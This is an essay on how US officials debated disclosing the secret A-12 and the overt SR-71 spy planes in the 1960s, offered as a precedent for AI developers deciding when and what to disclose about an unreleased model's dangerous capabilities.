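# The A-12 and SR-71 spy planes as a precedent for disclosing dangerous AI capabilities

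## The aircraft, the agencies and the question for AI

The A-12 and the SR-71 were American spy planes of the 1960s. Lockheed, an aircraft maker in Burbank, California, built both from one basic design, and both could cruise at about three times the speed of sound (Mach 3) at a height of about fifteen miles. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) flew the A-12 and kept its existence secret. The Air Force flew the SR-71, which President Lyndon Johnson revealed in July 1964, more than three years before its first mission. Five months earlier, he had revealed a third aircraft of the same family, an interceptor, in terms that concealed the A-12. Before those announcements, senior officials had argued for more than a year over whether to disclose an aircraft that no other country had. Much of the argument was in writing, and the government has since declassified a good deal of it, so readers can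 compare what the officials knew with what they told the public.

### The U-2 and the plane that was to replace it

The A-12's predecessor was the U-2, in effect a glider with a jet engine, which photographed Soviet military sites from 70,000 feet. The armed services had always done aerial reconnaissance. According to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA got this job instead because President Dwight Eisenhower and his scientific advisers feared that losing a military aircraft deep inside the Soviet Union could start a war. They wanted a non-military plane flown under cover by civilian pilots. The CIA kept this arrangement for the A-12.

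When the U-2 went into service in June 1956, CIA officers expected Soviet defences to catch up within two years. It lasted almost four, although Soviet radar tracked it from the first mission, as Robarge recounts in *Archangel* (2012). In that time it covered about 15 percent of Soviet territory. Its photographs helped persuade the CIA that Moscow was not rushing to build long-range missiles, which let Eisenhower resist pressure to buy obsolescent American missiles in a hurry.

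In the autumn of 1957 Richard Bissell, the CIA officer in charge of the U-2, began the search for a successor by commissioning a study of how a plane's speed, altitude and radar cross-section (roughly, how large it looks to radar) affected the odds of losing it. According to McIninch's *The Oxcart Story*, the study found that supersonic speed greatly reduced the chance of detection. Lockheed and Convair then competed to design a plane that would fly very fast and very high and reflect little radar. Lockheed won with the A-12 in August 1959. The CIA gave the programme the code name OXCART and signed a contract for twelve aircraft on 11 February 1960, eleven weeks before the Soviet Union shot down a U-2.

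On 1 May 1960 a CIA pilot, Francis Gary Powers, took off in a U-2 from Peshawar in Pakistan to fly across the Soviet Union to Norway. Near Sverdlovsk a surface-to-air missile exploded close enough to cripple the plane. Powers parachuted to the ground, where local farmers found him. Officials in Washington believed that no pilot could survive a crash from that height, so they used a cover story prepared in advance, that the plane had been on a weather flight for NASA. On 5 May the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had downed a spy plane, but did not mention the pilot. The Americans then added details to the weather story. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the cover story failed because officials had written it for the best case, in which neither the pilot nor the plane and its film survived.

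Eisenhower took public responsibility on 11 May, and five days later a summit in Paris collapsed when he refused to apologise. Accounts differ on whether he meant to continue the flights. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, in *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, he planned to. Pedlow and Welzenbach, who had full access to CIA records, write that he had already approved advice to end provocative intelligence operations against the Soviet Union, and that he told the Paris meeting the overflights would not resume. Their account is better documented. Whatever Eisenhower intended, his successor, President John F. Kennedy, said of such flights on 25 January 1961, "I have ordered that they not be resumed," according to the transcript published by The American Presidency Project.

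The loss of the U-2 confirmed the need for a faster plane, and because the first spy satellites had yet to prove reliable, Washington was willing to pay a great deal for one. But OXCART's plane, the A-12, was meant to fly over the Soviet Union, and two presidents had now ruled out such flights. A better aircraft could lower the odds of another shootdown, but there would still be a risk of another pilot on trial in Moscow. In July 1962 the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told the head of the CIA, John McCone, that he doubted anyone would ever use the A-12. McCone replied that he fully intended to send it over the Soviet Union. When he pressed the point with Kennedy the following April, the president said he hoped for better satellite pictures instead.

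### Three aircraft from one design

Lockheed designed the single-seat A-12 to reach 91,000 feet by the middle of a flight and to cruise at Mach 3.2, about 2,150 miles per hour, which is more than four times the speed of the U-2. Friction with the air would heat most of its skin to between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, too hot for aluminium, so the company made over 90 percent of the airframe from a titanium alloy. The alloy broke ordinary drills, and workers had to make each aircraft more or less by hand. Lockheed produced fifteen, including a two-seat trainer and two adapted to launch drones.

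The YF-12A was the Air Force's interceptor version, with a second seat for the man who worked the radar and fired its three missiles. It was meant to catch Soviet supersonic bombers long before they reached the United States. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed YF-12A* lists a speed above Mach 3 and a ceiling above 80,000 feet. The Air Force once imagined a fleet of a hundred but got only three. The sources disagree on when it ordered them. Robarge's appendix dates the order to October 1962, while the Department of Defense's *Triplesonic Interceptors* dates Lockheed's $1 million contract to October 1960. McIninch also gives 1960, which is probably right.

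The SR-71 was the Air Force's reconnaissance plane, and the one most people now think of as the Blackbird. Its official task was to photograph enemy territory after a nuclear exchange, though it could also do ordinary spying. It had two seats, weighed 15,000 pounds more than the A-12 when fully loaded and carried a wider range of sensors. The extra weight made it fly slightly slower and lower, but it held more fuel and could fly further. The museum's *Lockheed SR-71A* page lists a ceiling of over 85,000 feet. Lockheed built 31. The aircraft had other names before 1964. Robarge gives its original designation as RS-71, and a blog post, *rapid response part four section two* (2011), reports that the early manuals and crew handbooks called it the R-12. The blog is weak evidence for that detail, but an "R-12" in papers of the period is likely to be the SR-71.

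The programme cost far more than planned. Lockheed first quoted $96.6 million for twelve A-12s, or about $8 million each. By October 1961 spending had already reached $136 million, and the CIA cut its order to ten. In late November 1963, a week after Kennedy's death, McCone told President Johnson that the government had spent $400 million and would need $300 million more to finish the fifteen aircraft then on order for the CIA and the Air Force. That comes to nearly $47 million each, including development. Part of the overrun came from titanium and part from the engines, which arrived late and needed years of work before they could hold Mach 3.

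The main dates, from the choice of the design to the A-12's retirement, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1959 | A panel from the CIA, the Air Force and the Defense Department picks Lockheed's A-12 |
| 11 February 1960 | The CIA signs a contract for twelve A-12s |
| 1 May 1960 | A Soviet missile brings down Powers's U-2 |
| October 1960 | The Air Force orders the interceptor that becomes the YF-12A |
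| 30 April 1962 | The A-12 makes its first official flight, in Nevada |
| December 1962 | The Air Force orders six SR-71s, and 25 more the next August |
| 20 July 1963 | An A-12 reaches Mach 3 for the first time |
| 7 August 1963 | The YF-12A makes its first flight |
| 29 February 1964 | President Johnson announces the interceptor as the "A-11" |
| July 1964 | President Johnson reveals the SR-71 |
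| 22 December 1964 | The SR-71 makes its first flight |
| November 1965 | The CIA declares the A-12 ready for missions; the Bureau of the Budget proposes retiring it |
| 28 December 1966 | President Johnson decides to end the A-12 programme |
| 31 May 1967 | The A-12 flies its first mission, over North Vietnam |
| March 1968 | SR-71s begin to take over from the A-12 on Okinawa |
| May 1968 | The A-12 flies its last mission, over North Korea, on the 6th in Robarge's list and the 8th in McIninch's |
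| June 1968 | The last A-12s go into storage |

### Who answered to whom

OXCART belonged to the CIA. McCone, director of central intelligence since November 1961, was the A-12's most stubborn advocate. The CIA's contractor was the Skunk Works, a small division of Lockheed whose chief, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, had designed the U-2. When Bissell gave him the new project in August 1959, the two men agreed to run it just as they had run the U-2, with a very small staff, little paperwork and a good deal of trust. The Skunk Works later built the Air Force's versions too, so the same engineers knew all three aircraft, while most people who used one were not supposed to know about the others.

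The Air Force was OXCART's partner and soon became its competitor. It supplied the A-12's pilots, who left the service on paper and became CIA employees, as well as the tankers that refuelled the plane in flight and much of the ground support. Its orders for the YF-12A and SR-71 spread the development costs and made each A-12 somewhat cheaper. They also gave the country a second fleet of very similar spy planes, and by 1965 budget officials were asking why it needed both. The histories by McIninch, Robarge, and Pedlow and Welzenbach all come from inside the CIA, so they may favour the agency's aircraft when comparing it with the Air Force's.

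Between the two stood the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which managed American spying from aircraft and satellites. It had two masters. A paper in the files of the NRO states that its director took basic policy and supervision from both the secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence, which is to say from McNamara and McCone. The office dealt with both sides of the aircraft family. Its director, Brockway McMillan, ordered a review of plans for the Air Force's SR-71 unit at Beale Air Force Base in California. The CIA, for its part, wrote to the NRO's director in April 1963 about revealing the interceptor, in a memorandum with the frank title *Proposal for Surfacing an LRI Prototype as Cover for the OXCART Program*. (LRI stood for long-range interceptor.)

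"Surfacing" was the officials' word for making all or part of a secret programme public. The decision was too large for any one of these bodies, so it went to McNamara, McCone and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. A *Memorandum for the record, January 12* (1963), published by the Office of the Historian, shows the three of them in Bundy's office with the secretary of state, discussing what the note-taker called the "OXCART surfacing problem". They postponed the decision. McCone later wrote to his deputy, in a *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to the Deputy Director*, that two subjects needed an agreed policy, the surfacing of "the Ox" and the management of the NRO. The same few people were simultaneously disputing whether to disclose the aircraft and who controlled it.

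### The question for AI

An AI company can face a version of the surfacing problem. Suppose a leading laboratory finishes training a model in March and plans to launch it in September. In April, its testers ask the model to look for security flaws in a popular web browser. The model finds dozens that nobody has reported and writes working attacks for several of them.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at its time. The laboratory's model is a frontier model if it matches or beats the best general-purpose systems of that spring, and it will stop being one once newer models are well ahead of it. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused the model or if people lost control of it. Here, that ability is breaking into browsers that millions of people use. An unreleased model is one that its developer has and may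 use but the public cannot use. The laboratory's model is unreleased from March to September, even if the company's engineers work with it every day. It is also undisclosed until the company announces that it exists. If the company announced the model in June and released it in September, the model would be disclosed but unreleased for those three months.

In April, the laboratory knows something that nobody outside does, and it has to decide what to say, to whom and when. It could warn only the browser's maker, so that the flaws get fixed before an attacker finds them. It could tell a government agency, or give a few security teams early access to the model. It could publish the result, which would warn every software company but also tell rival laboratories and criminals that such a model is possible. Or it could keep quiet until September. Silence has no immediate downside, but it leaves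 everyone who relies on the browser exposed if another laboratory builds a similar model in the meantime, and the secret may get out anyway, because employees talk and outsiders notice things.

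## Covert and overt: what was secret about each aircraft

The laboratory in that example could announce its model in June without disclosing the browser attacks. Officials in the 1960s could likewise reveal that an aircraft existed and keep other facts about it secret. By 1967 the public had never heard of the A-12. It had known of the SR-71 for nearly three years, but much about that plane was still secret.

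### Clandestine, covert and overt

American officials distinguish "clandestine" from "covert", though the words mean much the same thing in everyday English. A clandestine operation is one the government runs so that outsiders do not notice it. In a covert operation, outsiders may notice the activity, but the government hides its own part or can plausibly deny it. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, uses "clandestine" for the tactical concealment of an activity and "covert" for the strategic concealment of its sponsor. An Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, makes the same distinction. An overt operation is one that the government acknowledges or that anyone can readily trace to it.

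A clandestine operation is one that goes unnoticed, such as a spy photographing a harbour from a hotel window. A covert operation may be noticed, but nobody can prove who was responsible, as when a mine of unknown origin sinks a ship. An operation can be both, and the CIA meant the U-2 flights to be. Soviet radar detected the flights at once, so they were not clandestine, but they remained covert in public until Khrushchev revealed that a pilot had been captured alive.

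American law uses "covert action" more narrowly, for attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the government's role becoming apparent. The term excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, so a flight that only took photographs would not count. Today the president must make a formal finding for a covert action but not for a clandestine activity, though Congress may still have to be told about the latter. None of these rules existed when the A-12 flew. The Congressional Research Service dates the first statute on congressional oversight of covert action to 1974. CIA officers of the 1960s also used "covert" loosely. When they called the A-12 a covert aircraft, they seem to have meant that it was secret and that the Air Force did not run it.

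### Six layers of disclosure

These words describe whole operations, and for an aircraft they are too coarse. Whoever holds a secret plane can reveal or withhold at least six facts about it: its existence, performance, purpose, sponsor, method and actual use. A clandestine flight is one whose actual use stays hidden, and a covert flight is one whose sponsor does. Neither word settles what the public may know about speed or cameras. In 1967 the two aircraft stood as follows:

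| Layer | A-12 | SR-71 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a plane? | Secret. Johnson had announced the interceptor version as the "A-11", but not this aircraft | Public since July 1964 |
| Performance: how fast, high and far does it fly? | Secret. The public had only rounded figures for the "A-11" and the records that a YF-12A set in May 1965 | Minimum figures public, exact limits classified |
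| Purpose: what is it for? | Secret | Public: the letters stood for "strategic reconnaissance" |
| Sponsor: who owns and flies it? | The CIA, which many people suspected of a role in the "A-11" but which the government never acknowledged | The Air Force, publicly |
| Method: how does it work? | Secret, including its cameras, radar-absorbing parts and jamming equipment | Maker and engine public, details of sensors and jamming equipment classified |
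| Actual use: where has it flown, and what did it find? | Secret. It flew 22 missions that year | No missions until March 1968, and those were secret too |

An overt aircraft was publicly acknowledged, but its detailed performance was still secret. When Johnson announced the "A-11", he said that this information would stay strictly classified, and the Air Force treated the SR-71 the same way. The public had a minimum speed and a minimum height, which were enough to impress people but of little help in aiming a missile.

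Outsiders also could not learn how ready the SR-71 was. In December 1966 Richard Helms, by then director of central intelligence, told a few senior officials that the plane was having serious technical problems. A year later the Pentagon was still waiting to equip it against enemy missiles before sending it over North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese would have welcomed the news that this famous plane was not yet ready for the war.

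### Deep and shallow secrets

The table lists what the public did not know, but not whether people knew that something was being withheld. The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, treats this as a basic difference between government secrets. He calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what it is, and deep if a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot ask about it, check it or influence it. The A-12 was a deep secret in 1963, while the SR-71's top speed was a shallow one, since any newspaper reader could work out that there was a figure and that the Air Force would not give it.

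Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it mainly to private dealings such as contracts. He turned her two categories into a scale. A government secret becomes shallower as more people know of it, as more kinds of people know, and as they know more. It is also shallower if they learn of it sooner, especially while they can still affect the policy. Cover stories tend to make a secret deeper, because officials then mislead observers as well as keeping quiet.

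Where the A-12 stood on this scale after 1964 depends on how one words the secret. Pozen illustrates the problem with the atomic bomb. During the Second World War everybody expected the government to be developing new weapons, but hardly anybody expected a nuclear one, so the bomb was a shallow secret if described as "a new weapon" and a deep one if described as "a nuclear weapon". Similarly, part of the secret that "America has a family of Mach 3 aircraft" came out in February 1964, and according to Robarge people widely assumed that the CIA was involved. But it was still a deep secret that the CIA had its own fleet of spy planes, apart from anything the president had announced. The announcements may even have deepened this secret, because someone who saw a strange, very fast jet over Nevada in 1963 had an explanation by 1965 and little reason to keep asking.

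A surprising number of people knew about the secret A-12 program. When the CIA planned to close it, the agency had to reassign or dismiss more than 2,000 government and contractor employees. Some civilian air traffic controllers had clearance, and the North American Air Defense Command had procedures to stop its radar stations from reporting the flights. Before the A-12's first missions, American officials briefed the prime ministers of Japan and Thailand and the president of the Republic of China on Taiwan. But the pilots' wives did not learn what their husbands had been doing until a medal ceremony in June 1968.

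Pozen also thinks it matters what sorts of people know a secret, because officials with different duties raise different objections. In his example, a CIA assassination plot changes course once a few Justice Department lawyers hear of it. Insiders also stopped the A-12, but they objected to its cost.

### What a separate CIA fleet was meant to buy

In November 1965, the month the CIA declared the A-12 ready, the Bureau of the Budget challenged the cost of keeping two fleets of similar aircraft. Its officials questioned the total number of planes and doubted that the CIA needed its own unit. They recommended closing the A-12 programme by September 1966 and buying no more SR-71s. A senior OXCART manager replied that this would "deny the United States Government a non-military capability" to photograph hostile territory from the air. McNamara rejected the bureau's proposal, probably because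 the SR-71 would not be ready by then.

The CIA's case for operating the A-12 rested on the word "non-military". The aircraft's better performance did not support that case, since the Air Force could have flown it just as well, as the Budget Bureau later suggested. Only the CIA could offer a civilian operator, which Eisenhower had wanted for the U-2. McIninch, writing for readers inside the government, claims that the A-12 "could be employed covertly", "or at least" with fewer people and less fanfare than an Air Force operation. The second benefit is much smaller, because a small detachment is convenient but does not let a president deny the operation.

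The officials who had to approve missions gave this benefit little weight. Proposals went to the 303 Committee, a group under the National Security Council that reviewed sensitive intelligence operations, and it turned down five CIA requests to deploy the A-12 to Okinawa. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's board of intelligence advisers mostly sided with the CIA, while the State and Defense Departments opposed the deployment. The opponents argued that basing the plane on Okinawa would almost certainly disclose it to "Japanese and other propagandists", in McIninch's words, and that the United States should not show what the aircraft could do until it had a more pressing need. On 12 August 1966 President Johnson upheld the refusal. The next month the committee also rejected flights over Cuba, saying they would disturb the calm there. For a year and a half, senior officials considered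 even CIA flights too sensitive, although the CIA had the plane for missions too delicate for the military.

In November 1965 the CIA's Board of National Estimates judged that China would quickly track any flights over its territory and that the Soviet Union would soon have a fairly complete picture of the operation. But the board predicted that China would not start a diplomatic quarrel unless it shot a plane down. If the board was right, the secrecy depended partly on the adversary's silence. Secrecy could keep the flights out of the newspapers and spare the governments that lent airfields and airspace embarrassment, but it would hide little from the countries being overflown.

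In the second half of 1966 a study group from the Budget Bureau, the Pentagon and the CIA narrowed the choice to three options. The government could keep both fleets, store the A-12s and let the CIA share the SR-71s, or close the A-12 programme in January 1968 and give all the missions to the Air Force. On 12 December Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, Charles Schultze, the budget director, and Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, voted to close the programme. Helms cast the only other vote, for sharing the SR-71s, which suggests that he cared more about having a civilian operator than about which plane it flew. When he heard about the SR-71's technical problems, he asked to keep the A-12 instead. The Budget Bureau still sent the majority's recommendation to President Johnson, who accepted it on 28 December, before the A-12 had flown a mission.

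### Twenty-nine missions from Okinawa

The condemned A-12 flew its first mission five months later. Officials in Washington feared that North Vietnam might secretly bring in missiles that could hit targets in the South. At lunch with the president on 16 May 1967, Helms proposed using the A-12 to look for them. Johnson agreed, and the first mission left Kadena Air Base on Okinawa on 31 May. Over the next year CIA pilots flew 29 missions: 24 over North Vietnam, two over Cambodia, Laos and the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams, and three over North Korea. Within two months analysts had enough evidence to conclude that there were no such missiles. In January 1968 an A-12 photographed the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship that North Korea had just seized, in a small bay north of Wonsan.

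The CIA tried to hide its role. It painted the aircraft black, with no markings except a red tail number, which it changed for every mission. The detachment used an Air Force name, the 1129th Special Activities Squadron.

The flights did not stay clandestine for long. No radar detected the first mission, but radar tracked the third, and by mid-August it had tracked four of the seven missions flown. On 28 October 1967 a North Vietnamese site fired a missile at an A-12 for the first time. Two days later the North Vietnamese fired at least six missiles at another A-12, and the pilot, Dennis Sullivan, saw one come within 100 to 200 yards. An inspection at Kadena found a piece of metal lodged in the wing near a fuel tank. Helms suspended the missions for more than five weeks. Soon after they resumed over North Vietnam, another missile missed an A-12 by well over a mile. Chinese radar tracked the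 first flight over North Korea.

It is harder to say how much deniability survived. A radar operator could see something flying at Mach 3 and 80,000 feet, and the United States had publicly announced that it had aircraft that could do this, so there can have been little doubt that the plane was American. There was also little reason to hide this over North Vietnam, which American planes were already bombing. The remaining secret was that the plane belonged to the CIA, not the Air Force. The US government did not acknowledge the CIA's ownership while the A-12 flew, and neither McIninch nor Robarge records a public protest from any country it flew over.

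But this last secret seems to have achieved little. Before the second flight over North Korea, the State Department worried about the diplomatic consequences if the plane came down there. Brigadier General Paul Bacalis reassured the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that it would cross the country in no more than seven minutes and that even a breakdown was very unlikely to bring it down in North Korea or China. In McIninch's account, Bacalis relied on the aircraft's speed and did not cite its civilian pilot. After Powers's trial, it would have been hard to argue that a civilian pilot made a lost spy plane harmless.

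The SR-71's record is a rough test of how much civilian ownership helped. From March 1968 it flew over North Vietnam from the same base as the A-12, and the Air Force openly owned it. By 1989 the SR-71 fleet had flown more than 3,500 sorties around the world, and no enemy had shot one down. In the CIA's defence, neither plane was ever sent deep into the Soviet Union in peacetime, the kind of flight that had worried Eisenhower. The A-12 spent most of its short career over a country the United States was openly fighting, where civilian ownership helped least.

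### The flyoff and the closure

Once the A-12 was producing good photographs, some of the president's advisers and several members of Congress began to regret the decision to end its programme. The CIA and the Air Force each claimed to have the better aircraft, so they held a contest, code-named NICE GIRL. For two weeks from 20 October 1967, planes of both types photographed and recorded the country along the Mississippi, one following the other over the same three courses after roughly an hour. Specialists from several intelligence organisations then compared the data from the two aircraft.

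The contest between the two aircraft had no clear winner. The A-12's camera covered a wider strip of ground in finer detail. The SR-71 also carried infrared detectors, a side-looking radar and equipment for recording electronic signals, so it could collect kinds of intelligence that the A-12 could not, though the quality of that intelligence was not yet very good. The missile attacks near Hanoi during the contest weakened the Air Force's case, because the SR-71 would have to leave some of those extra sensors behind to carry jamming equipment.

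The government kept both fleets for the time being and extended the life of five A-12s to the end of June 1968. But the cost of the Vietnam War was still rising, and a new study that spring proposed, among other ways to save money, moving the A-12s to the SR-71's base in California while leaving them under CIA control. Helms objected to combining the fleets on security grounds, and on 18 April he argued again for a covert reconnaissance capability under civilian management. On 16 May Clark Clifford, who had succeeded McNamara as secretary of defense, confirmed the closure of the A-12 program, and the president agreed five days later. Robarge attributes the decision to tight budgets and competition between the CIA and the Air Force rather than to any fault in the aircraft, and the inconclusive flyoff supports him.

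### The crash of 5 January 1967

Helms had good reason to keep the two fleets apart, because the CIA relied on outsiders confusing them. On 5 January 1967 the CIA pilot Walter Ray was returning from a routine training flight when his A-12, which had a failed fuel gauge, ran out of fuel about 70 miles from its Nevada base. Ray ejected but did not separate from his seat, so his parachute could not open and he died when he hit the ground. Searchers found the wreckage the next day and his body the day after.

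Officials now had to explain the loss of a plane whose existence was secret. They told the press through Air Force channels that an SR-71 on a routine test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California was missing and presumed down in Nevada. They described the pilot as a civilian test pilot, and newspapers linked him to Lockheed.

Much of the 1967 cover story was true. A Lockheed plane of the Blackbird family had crashed in Nevada, and its pilot was a civilian. Officials misstated only the model, the airfield and, by implication, the owner. When an A-12 crashed in Utah in 1963, the whole family was still secret, so they had to tell the press it was an F-105, a fighter-bomber that looked nothing like it. Anyone with some knowledge of aircraft who reached the wreck could have seen that the story was false. By 1967 they had a much better one. The SR-71 was publicly acknowledged, it had the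 same maker and engines as the A-12, and few outsiders could have told the two apart even intact. A reporter who checked would have found that SR-71s existed and that Lockheed employed civilian test pilots.

A crash can alert the public that a secret exists. Here the cover story gave people an explanation before they had a reason to ask for one. It worked only because Johnson had truthfully disclosed the overt SR-71 programme in 1964, which let officials use it as cover and lie convincingly about the covert A-12.

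The story hurt the reputation of the Air Force's SR-71 programme, because the service publicly took responsibility for an SR-71 loss that had not happened. Anyone who counted SR-71 accidents from the newspapers got the wrong total. Officials used the story again when an A-12 disappeared on 4 June 1968, two weeks after the president had confirmed the end of the A-12 programme. They announced that the missing plane was an SR-71. Jack Weeks had been test-flying the A-12 from Okinawa after an engine change, before it was due to fly home to storage. He was about 520 miles east of Manila when his base last heard from him, and searchers never found him or the plane.

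## Why officials moved from secrecy to disclosure, 1962 to 1964

Senior officials argued for more than a year before they agreed to reveal any of the aircraft. They repeatedly considered revealing the Air Force's interceptor, so that anyone who saw an A-12, or found the wreck of one, would mistake it for the interceptor.

When the A-12 first flew, in April 1962, officials had a cover story about an interceptor ready in case something went wrong. Soon afterwards, according to Robarge, the CIA and the Air Force replaced it with one about a system for launching satellites. Within a year they were considering the interceptor story again, this time to announce before anything went wrong.

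### The argument for secrecy

By late 1962 the Defense Department had two reasons to disclose the interceptor. Spending on the Air Force's versions was climbing, and the department could not explain it in public. Every test flight also risked a crash or sighting that would expose the whole programme. Disclosing the interceptor would explain both the spending and the strange aircraft. Supporters of the plan thought it was safe because news of an air-defence weapon would not suggest a new way of spying.

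James Killian and Edwin Land disagreed. Killian had been Eisenhower's science adviser, and Land, the head of Polaroid, had chaired the committee that advised the CIA on the A-12's design. Both now belonged to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, and a number of CIA officials took their side. Their argument had three steps:

1. The versions were so alike that disclosing any of them would give away the A-12's design innovations.
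2. Soviet engineers would use what they learned to develop countermeasures.
3. Countermeasures would destroy the A-12's value for reconnaissance.

The argument also holds only if the government could keep the secret long enough for the delay to matter, and if a president would send the A-12 over places where Soviet countermeasures could threaten it. Both conditions were open to doubt in early 1963, since Kennedy had ruled out flights over the Soviet Union two years before.

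An article from April 1964 gives a rough test of how much outsiders could learn from one version of the aircraft. J. S. Butz, the technical editor of *Air Force/Space Digest*, tried to work out its performance from two official side-view photographs and the open technical literature. From the shape of the engine inlets he correctly inferred a cruising speed slightly above Mach 3, though the president had already given a figure of more than 2,000 miles per hour. He underestimated the length at about 90 feet, when the A-12 measured over 101, and overestimated the take-off weight at more than 150,000 pounds, when it weighed at most about 124,000. He insisted that the plane must cruise between 70,000 and 80,000 feet, well below the 91,000 that Lockheed had designed the A-12 to reach. Soviet specialists may have done better, but the photographs and published figures did not give Butz the A-12's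 altitude, which a missile crew would have wanted to know.

In January 1963 the supporters of secrecy prevailed. At the meeting in Bundy's office on 12 January, McNamara asked for time to study the board's objections and discuss them with McCone, according to the record published by the Office of the Historian. The CIA (1992) history by Pedlow and Welzenbach reports that Killian and Land then put their case to Kennedy that month, with McCone supporting them and McNamara present, and persuaded both Kennedy and McNamara to keep the secret for the time being.

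### The memorandum of 10 April 1963

Within three months, part of the CIA had come round to the opposite view. Herbert Scoville, who ran the agency's research directorate, wrote the CIA memorandum of 10 April 1963 that proposed surfacing the interceptor as cover for OXCART. He began with the best evidence against his own proposal. The A-12 had been flying for a year without a single exposure, which was better than the CIA's most optimistic expectations. It had managed this even though Lockheed and Kelly Johnson were running the project much as they had run the U-2, a pattern that many outsiders knew. Scoville argued that the next year would be different:

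1. The programme had grown too large for complete concealment.
2. Public exposure was therefore "only a matter of time".
3. The CIA would need the same cover story whether it chose the moment or an accident did.
4. People would find the story more believable if the government volunteered it.
5. By waiting, the government gave up its choice of time and circumstances.

He concluded that controlled surfacing was better than carrying on as before.

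To show how large the programme had become, Scoville cited the more than 7,000 people in industry who already held full or partial clearance. The Air Force had ordered the SR-71, and the A-12s were flying more often. Colonel Jack Ledford, who ran the CIA office in charge of the aircraft, also warned that his security staff were seeing signs almost daily that people in the aviation business were aware of the work. Clearances could not stop people with no access to the secret from "putting two and two together" from ordinary business clues, and some of their guesses about Johnson's work were right.

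The weak point in Scoville's argument is the move from "only a matter of time" to "soon". Most secrets come out eventually, but their holders can still gain a good deal from delay. Scoville himself wanted to delay the announcement until around 15 July 1963, when the first interceptor would be ready to show at Edwards Air Force Base and, he hoped, the Senate would have finished its hearings on the TFX, a disputed fighter contract. He acknowledged that an accident before July would deprive the CIA of the advantage he was arguing for. So he too thought some delay was worth some risk, but he disagreed with Killian and Land about how much.

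Scoville wanted the cover story to contain as much truth as it could without endangering the A-12. Under his draft, the Defense Department would announce a prototype interceptor and name its maker, engine and weapons, but give no performance figures. It would say the plane had come out of a limited competition between Convair and Lockheed in 1959, which had taken place, but for a spy plane. It would explain the secrecy as an attempt to hide future American air defences from the Soviet Union. Scoville meant the claims about the competition and the secrecy for Congress, where he expected demands for an investigation into why Lockheed had received such a contract in secret and with little competition. He proposed to brief a few more senior members before any announcement.

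McNamara vetoed the plan. The CIA's later account of the veto does not include his reasons, and the decision is hard to reconcile with his department's worries a few months earlier. The TFX hearings may have influenced him, since they concerned his own choice of contractor.

### A crash, an editor and a second attempt

On 24 May 1963, six weeks after Scoville's memorandum, an A-12 crashed 14 miles south of Wendover, Utah, where the public could find it. The CIA pilot, Ken Collins, was flying below the speed of sound through heavy cloud when ice blocked the tube that measured his airspeed. His instruments gave false readings, the plane stalled and went into an inverted spin, and he ejected at about 25,000 feet. He was wearing an ordinary fabric flying suit, so he avoided some awkward questions on his way back to the test site. Crews recovered the wreckage within two days, and officials tracked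 down the witnesses and asked them to sign secrecy agreements.

The government's approved plan for such an accident was to use the satellite-launching story. Scoville had reported that several people doubted anyone would believe it, though he saw little choice but to use it if something happened. Officials instead told the press that the plane was an F-105, perhaps because a routine fighter crash would interest fewer reporters than the crash of a plane that launched satellites. The story worked so well that official records still listed the loss as an F-105 when McIninch wrote his history.

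Both sides could use the crash to support their case. The secret had survived the kind of accident Scoville feared, which suggests that the CIA was good at containing one. But this crash was easier to contain because the pilot lived, his clothes were unremarkable, and the plane did not come down in a city. McIninch writes that the CIA was already worried about how much longer the project could stay secret as the number of A-12s grew, and that the loss made the question urgent.

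Routine testing created other risks. At full speed the A-12 had a turning radius of 86 miles, so even its shortest flights covered a large area, and airline crews began to see it. Some people on the ground seem to have reported it as a UFO, since Robarge notes that UFO reports rose and fell with the A-12's flight schedule. In early 1962 the CIA had prepared for sightings by briefing Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency, who then briefed his regional chiefs. Controllers who noticed an unusually fast, high aircraft had orders to report it in writing and not mention it on the radio. In June 1962 a truck carrying a crated A-12 collided with a Greyhound bus, and project managers quickly paid $4,890 for the damage to avoid having to explain the wide load in court. These precautions worked, but some of them also made more people aware that there was something to hide.

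Journalists were harder to keep quiet. Richelson's *The U-2, OXCART, and the SR-71* (2002) summarises notes of a CIA meeting on 27 September 1963, where officials heard that the editor of *Aviation Week* had solid information about a successor to the U-2. The editor had told the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency that he would not publish as long as no one else did. McCone told the meeting that OXCART was "going to blow sooner or later" and asked several aides to study the problem.

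By 8 October McCone was more worried. According to the CIA's *Diary Notes* (1963), he asked his deputy, General Marshall Carter, to speed up the agency's recommendations on disclosure. The official who kept the notes gathered that Carter and others opposed disclosure, while McCone seemed to think the secret would "blow any day" and that the CIA needed some plan.

Six days later McMillan, the director of the NRO, made the same argument as Scoville at a meeting on contingency plans. James Cunningham, a senior officer in Ledford's office, recorded it in the CIA's *Surfacing of the LRI* (1963), a memorandum of 18 October. McMillan brought up the "Hotz incident", presumably the approach by Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, and argued that a carefully prepared surfacing, at a time the government chose, would do much less damage than one forced by a mishap or a newspaper. Cunningham remarked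 that this was "identical to the position we took six months ago", before McNamara's veto.

Like Scoville, McMillan wanted to disclose only the interceptor. He thought decisions about the SR-71 could wait, probably until 1965, when it would start to appear in numbers. Most of those at the meeting also wanted to move early, because they thought the announcement would otherwise fail in its purpose. If the public already knew about an interceptor, officials could use it to explain a wreck that somebody found, but mentioning it for the first time after the wreck turned up would look like an excuse.

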